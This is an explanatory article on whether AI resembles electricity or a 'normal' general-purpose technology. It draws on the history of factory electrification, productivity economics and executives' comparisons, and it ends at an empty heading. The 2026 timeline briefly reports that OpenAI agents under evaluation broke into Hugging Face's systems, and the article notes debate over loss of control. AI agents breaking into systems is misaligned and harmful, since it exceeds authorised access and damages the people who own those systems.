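# AI as Electricity, General-Purpose Technology and Normal Technology: The History and Merits of the Comparison

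## What it means to compare AI with electricity or call it a normal technology

Since the mid-2010s, engineers, economists and politicians have explained artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with electricity. The comparison places AI among the few inventions, such as the steam engine, the car and the internet, that reached almost every trade and household but that people still learned to operate, pay for and regulate. Others hold that AI has no precedent, because no earlier technology could choose its own steps toward a goal or help design its successor. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, frames the dispute as whether AI is normal, and thinks the most urgent arguments over AI policy depend on the answer.

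The word "normal" comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can have large effects. Thompson's list of what has been normal in the past includes financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and long periods of unsafe practice before regulators acted, as in American coal mining and meatpacking. The opposing camp expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Thompson observes that cars, by contrast, changed the world without turning themselves into anything else.

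Both descriptions frame AI as a particular kind of thing and so shape expectations about its speed, risk and control. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such framing misdirects public concern and law, and gives the example of "hallucination", the usual name for a chatbot's false statements, which suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth. A review in the law journal Jotwell predicted that the phrase "normal technology" would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, because they were not dividing technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, rejects the phrase as a critic of AI.

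### How an argument from analogy works

A comparison may only illustrate. It becomes an argument when someone uses the known facts of one case to support an unproven claim about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form, with S for the known case (the source) and T for the new one (the target):

1. S is similar to T in certain known respects.
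2. S has some further feature Q.
3. Therefore T also has Q, or some feature like it.

An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think living creatures might inhabit them. The similarities were real, but they gave little support to the conclusion.

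The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied names for the parts. The accepted similarities are the positive analogy, the accepted differences are the negative analogy, and the feature carried over, whose presence in the new case nobody has yet established, is the hypothetical analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse set the parts side by side in a table. For electricity and AI it might look like this:

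| Part of the argument | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Industries of many kinds use it | Industries of many kinds use it |
| Similarity | Power and motors grew cheaper and better over decades | Models grow cheaper and better |
| Difference | A motor does only what its operator sets it to do | Some systems choose their own intermediate steps |
| Difference | Users had to install wiring and machines first | New versions reach phones and computers people already own |
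| Feature carried over | The largest gains in output came decades after the invention | The largest gains will come decades after the invention |

Hesse called the relations across such a table horizontal and those within a column vertical. A long list of horizontal matches is worth little unless the vertical relation, which connects the shared features to Q, also holds in the new case. In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) similarly defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements look alike. By this definition, AI can be analogous to electricity even if a data centre doesn't resemble a power station.

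The forecast that AI will take decades to spread depends on why electricity spread slowly. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of installed horsepower in the United States around 1900 and over 80% by 1930, and much of the benefit came from redesigning factories around them. The comparison supports the forecast if reorganisation caused the delay and AI requires as much of it. The support is much weaker if the delay came mostly from the cost of generators and wiring, because a new AI model can reach its users on the day of release. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant availability removes one obstacle and has probably made AI spread slightly faster, but they think learning curves, habits and the structure of organisations still slow it down.

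The philosopher John Norton argues that every analogical inference gets its support from a particular fact connecting the two cases, and that no general schema can provide it. Bartha replies, in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, that this works well only for a restricted class of inferences and that formal criteria also matter. On either account, settling the matter requires finding out what holds users back, rather than adding more resemblances between AI and electricity.

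Analogies also differ in how much they are meant to establish. Calling a claim "plausible" can mean that it has some degree of probability, or only that it deserves investigation. The electricity comparison easily meets the weaker standard, but using it to predict when AI will affect the economy requires much stronger support. An analogy can also outlast its usefulness. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as if they were tuning forks and searched the light they emit for musical patterns. Quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way. The encyclopedia warns that a misleading analogy can become so entrenched that researchers begin to construct data to fit it.

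Comparing AI with a different technology can lead to different conclusions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics" and uses the comparison to argue for third-party audits, incident reporting and export controls. It identifies speed of spread as the main difference between the two, since AI has far lower barriers to entry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Electricity is a closer match in this respect because it is also used across the economy.

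### Four claims inside one comparison

"AI is like electricity" can carry at least four claims.

- **Ordinariness:** AI is a tool that people use, and what happens with it depends on them.
- **Magnitude:** AI will change nearly everything.
- **Pace:** the large changes will take decades.
- **Control:** institutions, including companies, courts and regulators, can cope with it.

None of these claims entails another, and four people could use the sentence to make four different ones. A company founder may be making only the claim about magnitude, that every business will depend on AI, while expecting this within five years, through autonomous systems that regulators can't keep up with. An office manager may mean that AI is one more utility on the monthly bill. She can think its effects are small and already here, and still doubt that her employer or the government will handle them well, since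 institutions have mishandled plenty of ordinary products. An economist may mean only that the effects will be delayed. He can expect the eventual gain to be modest, regard the newest systems as more than tools, and have no confidence in the authorities. A safety engineer may be thinking of the wiring codes and inspectors that made a lethal technology tolerable. She can believe that AI can be controlled while expecting it to spread fast, act with some independence, and matter less than its promoters hope.

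Published writing separates the claims in similar ways. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* predicts that AI will fade into the background as electricity did, but faster, perhaps from around 2040. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Vinsel (2026) calls the way people are adopting generative AI normal, "boring even", but this judgement is about behaviour and leaves open how large the change will eventually be. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens disputes the claims about ordinariness and control, and suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

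Narayanan and Kapoor assert all four claims, but they argue for the economic and safety claims separately. Their economic case is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to use. Their safety case is that people can keep AI systems under control without scientific breakthroughs. They write that the two sets of arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. Their confidence in the safety case has since shifted. In September 2026 they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, though they remained cautiously optimistic that investment and policy could keep control in step with capability.

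Ordinariness is perhaps the hardest of the four to test, because two descriptions can fit the same system. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares AI to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. AI can be seen as an instrument that people use, or as an actor whose effects nobody can fully predict or trace to any one person. The paper argues that existing policy models fail because they treat AI only as an instrument. Evidence about how fast AI spreads cannot show which description is right, since either kind of thing could spread quickly or slowly.

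### The basic vocabulary

*Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate new text. An *application* is a product built on such a method. *Adoption* is a person's or organisation's decision to use it, and *diffusion* is the spread of the technology into actual use. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages with one case. Large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the application, and early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, *adaptation*, people change how they do things, and his example is extreme personalization.

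A technology's diffusion is a matter of how many people use it, how much, and for what, and is easily confused with its availability. Hundreds of millions of people had a product that included OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But almost a year after the models' release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

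*Productivity* is output relative to what goes into producing it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain, and economists often read it as a rough sign of better technology and organisation. An impressive invention can take years to affect either measure.

A *tool* does a limited job at its user's direction, while an *agent* is given a goal and works towards it, choosing its steps as it goes. The distinction is loose, and the same model can be either, depending on the software around it. The European Commission advises that "AI agent" has no legal definition and is not a separate category in the EU's AI Act. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool to describe its place in society. They say that whether it helps an individual user to think of a chatbot as an intern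 or a tutor is a different question.

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, or to far faster economic growth. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long the transition lasts. Even a slow takeoff may take only years, while electrification took decades.

### Three meanings of "general-purpose"

Economists call electricity a *general-purpose technology*. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) lists three characteristics of such technologies: many sectors use them as an input, they have inherent potential for improvement, and they make research and development in those sectors more productive. The electric motor has the third characteristic because cheap power, available in small units, let manufacturers redesign their plants.

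Calling AI a general-purpose technology suggests that its economic gains will come slowly at first. In the growth model of *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general-purpose technology first draws investment into complementary inputs, and output and productivity grow slowly or even fall during that phase. Faster growth comes only afterwards. The classification therefore offers an explanation for disappointing statistics, but that explanation needs to be checked against others, including the possibility that AI is less useful than hoped.

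Economists abbreviate "general-purpose technology" as GPT. In the names of OpenAI's models, such as GPT-5, the letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer", which describes the model's design and training, not its economic effects.

EU law uses a third term, *general-purpose AI model*. Article 3(63) of the AI Act, reproduced on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *General-purpose AI models*, defines it as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems or applications. The definition gives training on a large amount of data with self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels) as a typical case and excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act's *Recital 97* distinguishes the model from an AI system, which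 needs further components such as a user interface.

A model could pass the legal test for being general-purpose on its first day on sale, because the test concerns what the model can do. The economic test depends on what happens across industries over years, so a model can count as general-purpose under EU law while economists are still looking for evidence that the underlying technology is general-purpose.

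### Dates

- **1990:** The economic historian Paul David compares the computer with the dynamo, to explain why a major technology can take so long to raise productivity.
- **1995:** Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's paper, in circulation since 1992, appears in a journal and gives economists their standard account of general-purpose technologies.
- **2017:** The computer scientist Andrew Ng spreads the slogan "AI is the new electricity". The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that AI's benefits are missing from productivity figures mainly because of delays in putting it to use.
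- **2023:** The paper "GPTs are GPTs" asks whether OpenAI's kind of model is a general-purpose technology. The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a pause on "giant AI experiments".
- **2024:** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts AI that employers could take on like a remote worker. The AI Act enters into force.
- **April 2025:** *AI as Normal Technology* appears two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor say the timing was a coincidence.
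- **2026:** Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, under evaluation, break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor revise their views on safety in September, the same month in which President Trump urges the United Nations to call the technology "super intelligence".

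## How factories were electrified, and the economics drawn from it, 1880s to 2005

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, one engine usually drove every machine in the building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the system from engineering journals of the period. The engine turned iron or steel line shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts, and more belts carried it down to the machines. To start a loom or a lathe, the operator worked a clutch or pulled a lever that moved the belt onto a turning pulley.

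The shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were running, and by various estimates turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When the engine or a shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Fire could spread through the holes where belts passed between floors, so owners often enclosed the belts in expensive "belt towers".

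### From line shafts to a motor on each machine

Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. Most early users put a large motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The weaving floor worked as before, but the mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, because wires carried power much further than shafts could.

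This change saved little money, because fuel or purchased electricity usually made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a finished product. A factory that cut its coal use by a quarter lowered its total costs by less than 1%. In large plants, a big steam engine was often cheaper to run than a motor.

In the 1890s some engineers divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called *group drive*. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. A department could now stop its motor when it had no work, and a breakdown no longer halted the whole plant. The short shafts could also point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power with belts from a central shaft.

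*Unit drive* gave every machine its own motor. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it except for the largest machines, because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups. The machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so one shared motor can be fairly small, while separate motors must each meet their machine's peak demand.

The gains came from what factories could do once the shafts were gone. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, so that material moved forward through the plant instead of back and forth. Overhead cranes could use the cleared space, and because roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, builders could put in skylights. The United States Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its floor. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports from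 manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These figures came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they may overstate the usual gain. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

Electrification also changed factory work. According to an account on History News Network, workers who controlled their own motors made more decisions, so they needed more training, and contracts that encouraged them to take responsibility. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that technologically advanced employers began to look for people with a high-school education. Employers valued them because they could follow instructions, adjust to new routines and work reliably, though school had not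 taught them to run electrified machinery.

### Why the gains waited until the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long all this took. The productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
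| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

For forty years manufacturers added capital faster than output grew. In the 1920s output grew faster than capital, rising by about 64% while hours worked fell by about 5%.

Part of the delay came from the supply of electricity. In 1909, factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919, 57% of the capacity ran on electricity from utilities, which had built larger stations with steam turbines and taken over smaller systems. David and Wright think electrification gathered momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when the utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms.

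The rest of the delay came from the factories. An owner with a serviceable steam plant had little reason to scrap it, and one shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes. In this history, reorganisation is therefore an important cause of the delay, but neither Devine nor David and Wright measure how many years it accounts for and how many were spent waiting for cheap power.

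The labor market also changed in the 1920s. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants a year had been arriving in the United States. The war interrupted this, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 ended it. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers began to hire more selectively and tried to keep the workers they had. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to the combination of electrification and these labor market changes, in a decade when firms were investing heavily in new plants.

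Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth like yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and growth like mushrooms, which spring up in scattered places. They classify the growth of the 1920s as yeast-like, which is what one would expect if a widely used technology caused it.

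### David's answer to the computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in IMF 2025). American firms were buying computers in large numbers while productivity growth stayed low. This became known as the Solow paradox, and it was awkward for economists because they had learned to treat growth in total factor productivity as a measure of technical progress.

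David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, answered with the history of factory electrification. He suggested that an observer in 1900 could have said of dynamos (electric generators) what Solow said of computers. It took roughly two more decades for electric motors to supply half of factory power. On this view, the productivity figures for the computer era were disappointing because the transition had barely begun. In a longer version of the argument, David (1989) conceded that the analogy "would have many limitations were it to be interpreted very literally". He wanted it to show that each puzzling feature of the 1980s had a precedent.

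David and Wright later compared the two cases more closely, and put the computerisation of the American economy in the late 1980s at about the level that the electrification of manufacturing had reached at the start of the century. They also argued that the personal computer's versatility had delayed its benefits. In the 1970s firms had bought dedicated word processors, which did one job for staff who produced contracts and forms all day. In the 1980s the more flexible personal computer displaced them. Offices used it for presentations and spreadsheets, or as a mainframe terminal, and mostly kept their existing routines. David and Wright compared this stage with group drive, in which factories added motors without rethinking the layout.

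### Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model

David explained the delay historically. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg built a formal model to explain why a market would develop a general-purpose technology too slowly. The model rests on the third characteristic they attributed to such technologies, *innovational complementarities*. A better motor makes it more worthwhile to redesign a factory, and redesigned factories create demand for better motors.

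In simplified notation, let *z* be the quality of the general-purpose technology and *T*ₐ the level of technology in user sector *a*. Each sector chooses *T*ₐ to maximise its own return, Πₐ(*z*, *T*ₐ) − Cₐ(*T*ₐ), where Cₐ is the cost of the innovation. The supplier chooses *z* to maximise its revenue from all sectors minus the cost of improvement. Complementarity means that a higher *z* raises the payoff from a higher *T*ₐ, and vice versa. Since neither the supplier nor the sectors count the gains their choices bring to others, *z* and the *T*ₐ all end up lower than if someone maximised the combined return.

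Economists call an uncounted effect of this kind an externality, and the model has two. The vertical externality is between the supplier and each user, because whoever innovates pays the whole cost but shares the return. The horizontal externality is among the users. Each sector that adopts the technology enlarges the market that pays for improving it, and the other sectors benefit from this without paying for it.

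A made-up example shows the coordination problem. A motor maker can develop a better motor at a cost of 10. The textile and printing sectors can each redesign their factories at a cost of 4. A sector gains 12 if it has both the better motor and redesigned factories, and nothing if it has only one of them. The motor maker collects half of any gain through the motor's price.

| Who invests | Motor maker | Textiles | Printing | Total |
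|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both user sectors, without the motor maker | 0 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Motor maker and textiles only | −4 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| All three | +2 | +2 | +2 | +6 |

Everyone gains if all three invest. But a motor maker that expects only one customer won't invest, and neither will a mill owner who doubts that the better motor is coming. If all three wait, none has a reason to invest first, and an investment worth 6 never happens.

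If the better motor costs 14 to develop, the project is still worth doing, because the total gain of 24 exceeds the total cost of 22. But the motor maker collects only 12, so it will refuse even if both customers have promised to redesign. A deal that gave it 7.5 from each customer would cover its costs and still leave each customer ahead by 0.5. All three would have to agree on this before anyone knew how large the gains would be, which is why Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected ordinary market dealings to produce "too little, too late" innovation.

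Some companies seem to have tried to solve this problem. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. A manufacturer who hesitated to pay for a redesign could shift part of the risk to the utility, and the utility gained a buyer for its electricity.

Later theorists built models that produce the slow phase. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models sectors that adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption sets off a two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. In other models, the slowdown comes from workers' skills becoming obsolete, from investment in knowledge that yields nothing at first, or from statistics that miss new goods, an idea that later economists developed into the productivity J-curve. Because such different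 mechanisms predict the same dip, the models are less useful for explaining why a particular economy is slow.

### Electricity measured against information technology

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, used Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's characteristics to compare electricity with information technology (IT) in the United States. They dated the start of the electrical era to 1894, when electricity reached 1% of horsepower in the median industry, and the start of the IT era to 1971, when IT reached 1% of the median industry's capital stock. The electrical era ended around 1929, when adoption levelled off. The IT era was still under way when their data ended in 2003.

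Electricity was more pervasive than IT. Manufacturing industries all adopted it at about the same time, whereas some sectors had hardly any IT before 1985. But IT improved much faster. The price of electricity relative to consumer goods fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century, while the quality-adjusted price of computers fell by a factor of about 10,000 in forty years. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the price per kilowatt-hour leaves out improvements in electric motors. Patents and trademarks per person and the value of companies newly listed on the stock market surged in both eras, more strongly in the IT era.

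Despite the fall in prices, households bought personal computers no faster than earlier households had connected to electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau explain this by the difficulty of learning to use a computer, and suggest that rapidly falling prices may even have slowed adoption by giving buyers a reason to wait. With electricity, the obstacle had been wiring, especially in the countryside.

Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that David was right and that both eras went through the same process, with turbulence and slower growth followed by faster growth. Their evidence for this pattern is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Productivity growth had already been falling for more than a decade when the IT era began, so the arrival of computers cannot have started that decline. They also tested whether manufacturing industries with more new companies had become more electrified. Across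 only 15 industries, the relationship was positive but statistically insignificant.

### Does the concept pick out anything definite?

Jovanovic and Rousseau remark that most technologies have the three characteristics to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. Which ones make the list is therefore largely a matter of judgement. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar proposed four criteria: wide scope for improvement, many uses, use in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. According to David and Wright, the three economists' candidates included the waterwheel, the railway, lasers, the internet and the factory system. Another contributor to the same volume nominated chemical engineering. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", and doubted that history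 had been long enough to contain so many separate revolutions.

The economic historian Alexander Field went further and questioned whether historians need the concept of a general-purpose technology. His work on the American economy of the 1930s describes progress in many areas at once, which a single technology does not explain well.

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar replied that the mistake is to define these technologies by their effects on the economy. They would define them by what the technology is like and how people use it, and they accept that some borderline cases will be uncertain, as with any classification. Their broader definition includes the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, each of which had a single generic purpose but served the whole economy. This avoids the circularity, since nobody has to wait for a productivity boom before classifying the technology. It also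 makes the concept much less useful for prediction. On their account, a general-purpose technology can renew growth without causing a slowdown or a surge, so the label alone is no reason to expect a delay.

### Whether one slow case supports a rule

Evidence from other countries gives David's argument some support. David and Wright found that productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and that output grew faster than capital in every industry group. In Japan, productivity growth in manufacturing rose from 2.2% a year to 4.3% in the 1920s and then fell back, though an older set of estimates shows the 1920s as the slower decade. Both countries also caught up quickly once they began to electrify. By 1930 Japan had electrified its factories more completely than the United States, using borrowed technology. The American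 delay was therefore long partly because the United States went first, and a country adopting a proven system need not wait as long.

Studies using wider data attribute less growth to electricity. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* covers electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. It finds that the spread of electric power in the early twentieth century brought no general productivity boost, and that gains varied widely. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, re-estimated American productivity from 1899 to 1941 with more sectors and better measures of the quality of labour. They reject the yeast account, in which growth came from one dominant technology such as electricity, and Field's claim that the 1930s were the most productive decade of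 the century. Their results fit growth from many separate sources of innovation. This is compatible with the factory story, which concerns particular plants, but it reduces how much of the national boom electricity can explain.

Steam and computers are the other two standard cases. According to the IMF, the benefits of steam came late because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy, and because it required moving workers into factories. Devine found, though, that factory owners who switched from water to steam power made few changes to their layouts. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) separated growth due to more capital per worker from growth due to total factor productivity, for steam, electricity and computers. He estimated that computers and communications were already making a relatively large contribution to growth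 before 1995, and thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from them sooner.

David and Wright, who had a greater stake in the parallel than anyone, thought the history of the dynamo showed only that it was too early in the 1980s to be disappointed in computers. They did not think it could show that a surge in productivity was bound to follow, or how fast computers would spread, because both depended on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make.

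## Comparisons with electricity and fire, 2014 to 2026

Economists had used the dynamo to explain why new technologies take time to raise productivity. The writers and executives who later compared AI with electricity were mostly thinking of the finished grid, with current available in every building and people paying for what they use.

In *A New Kind of Mind* (2010), Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, imagined a cheap artificial intelligence that people could apply "wherever we now apply electricity". He thought it would disrupt life hundreds of times more than electrification had, mostly through small amounts of intelligence added to vending machines, shoes, tax returns and email. He expected the number of things containing AI to matter more than how clever it was.

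Kelly returned to the idea in an article for Wired in October 2014. His summary of it, *How to Use Artificial Intelligence*, described a cloud service from which customers would buy "as much IQ as you need on demand". He predicted that network effects would leave only two or three large companies providing it, because a service with more users learns more, which improves it and attracts still more users. He preferred the name "Artificial Smartness" because he didn't want the product to be conscious.

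In a blog post on the article, Wladawsky-Berger (2014) placed Kelly and himself in the "AI-as-a-tool camp", which saw AI as the next in a line of tools that included electricity, cars and the internet. The alternative view, as he described it, was that AI differs radically from earlier tools because it embodies intelligence. Kelly held the tool view and still expected AI to become a utility with effects far larger than those of electricity.

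### Andrew Ng at Stanford

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, spread the slogan. On 25 January 2017 he gave a talk at Stanford's business school titled "AI is the New Electricity". According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he said he and his colleagues had been making the comparison for about half a year.

Ng said that electric power had changed transport, manufacturing, farming and health care about a century earlier, and that he had "a hard time thinking of an industry that I don't think AI will transform". The most likely exception he could name was hairdressing, but a friend who taught robotics had told him that she could build a robot to cut his hair. He thought the transformation was well under way in financial technology, about half complete in logistics and just beginning in health care.

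The technology behind this claim was fairly narrow. Ng said that almost all of AI's economic value came from *supervised learning*, in which software learns to turn an input into a response by studying many examples of inputs paired with responses. Given many emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, it learns to sort new ones. The same method could turn speech into text or predict whether a user would click on an advertisement, and Ng thought that predicting clicks was possibly its most lucrative use. He told Baidu's product managers, as a rule of thumb, that AI could automate, now or soon, anything a typical person can do with at most one second of thought.

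Data and talent were the scarce resources. Baidu had trained its speech recognition on 50,000 hours of audio and its face recognition on 200 million images, while the largest datasets in academic papers on object recognition had perhaps 15 million. Companies also needed people who could work out where a spam filter or a speech recogniser fitted into their business, because "you can't just download an open source package". An industry had to digitise before AI had data to learn from, as American hospitals were doing with electronic health records. This part of the talk is closer than the slogan to the history of factory electrification, because mill owners also had to rework their plants before electric motors brought much benefit.

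Lynch (2017), who wrote up the talk for the business school on 11 March, reported that Ng considered fears of AI replacing humans misplaced. That is accurate for the fear of machines taking control. Ng compared worrying about "evil AI killer robots" with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has landed there yet, so he wouldn't know how to work productively on the problem. He saw no clear path to sentient AI and accused a small group of stoking the fear because it brought them funding. But he also said that the timing of breakthroughs is very hard to predict, which weakens the Mars comparison as a reason to put the problem off.

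However, when the host asked what scared him about AI, he said job displacement, a concern Lynch also reported. He expected AI to compete directly with many people for their work, and he wanted governments to pay unemployed people to study.

### Pichai's larger claim

In January 2018, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called AI "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". He was speaking at an event that MSNBC and the news site Recode taped for television, as The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai compares impact of AI to electricity and fire* reported. He added that fire kills people, and that humanity had learned to harness it but also had to overcome its downsides. A few days later, on 24 January, he told an audience at Davos that AI was "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on", according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could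 be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018).

Pichai repeated the claim in a broader form on the CBS programme 60 Minutes in April 2023, calling AI more profound than "fire or electricity or anything that we've done in the past", as Prakash (2023) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*.

Pichai gave his reasons more fully in a 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He first asked himself whether he was overrating AI because he was living through its arrival, and recalled thinking during his own surgery that anaesthesia must be the greatest invention ever. He still ranked AI first because, he said, it was progressing very fast with no clear limit, could improve itself, and could "achieve things on its own". These are all differences from electricity, so they support his ranking but weaken any argument that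 relies on AI being like electricity. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that AI was "the biggest platform shift of our lifetimes" (Business Today, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026), which is a smaller claim than one about all of human history.

Ng used the comparison with electricity mainly to reassure managers, who knew electricity as a useful technology that had been good for business and that nobody expected to turn against them. Pichai said AI would surpass electricity. By also comparing AI to fire, he could admit the danger while suggesting that people would master it.

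Neither Pichai nor Ng derived a timetable from the comparison. Pichai's claim that AI is more profound than fire ranks the two but doesn't imply how soon AI's effects will come. Ng expected AI to transform nearly every industry "in the next several years", but he based this on what supervised learning could already do, not on the history of electricity, which would have suggested decades.

In remarks that Kras (2017) transcribed that June, Ng forecast that new radiologists would have "a perfectly fine 5 year career", because software was getting much better at reading scans. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said at Davos that there were more radiologists than ever, according to NVIDIA's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*. Huang sells AI hardware and likes the example because it suggests that AI creates jobs, but if his count is right,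 Ng expected software to replace radiologists far too soon.

### Intelligence on a meter

By 2026 AI companies were comparing AI to electricity to justify investment. On 11 March, about two weeks after OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* in Washington. According to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he described intelligence as a future "utility" that customers would buy from OpenAI "on a meter", as they already buy power and water. The meter would count tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and produces.

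Altman argued that OpenAI should spend heavily on capacity before the revenue arrived and "flood the market". Demand for AI was rising steeply, he said, and if OpenAI could not meet it, either the price would climb until mainly rich people could pay, or society would have to ration AI by central planning, which he thought almost always goes badly. The comparison with electricity makes such spending look prudent, since a power station also has to be built before anyone can buy its output.

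He also wanted intelligence to become "too cheap to meter", a phrase he had already used in July 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*). Altman conceded that it was an old phrase from the energy industry that "didn't quite work". It also fits poorly with his business plan, because a company that charges by usage needs a product worth metering. He may have meant only that each token would get much cheaper while people used far more of them. By his estimate, the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about a thousandfold in the roughly 16 months between OpenAI's first reasoning model and its latest. The price of electricity fell far more slowly.

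Critics interpreted the word "utility" differently. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* imagined someone unable to pay an intelligence bill, and pointed out that governments subsidise utilities. OpenAI's executives had earlier suggested that the government might back their investments, then retreated from the idea. When Altman's remark circulated again in May 2026, people also argued about who would control AI, according to Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'*.

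At the same event, Altman said his favourite comparison was the transistor, which was hard to discover but whose principle soon became clear to everyone. He expected the principles of AI to become common knowledge too, and thought companies would compete on infrastructure and on know-how that is hard to copy.

### AI as national infrastructure

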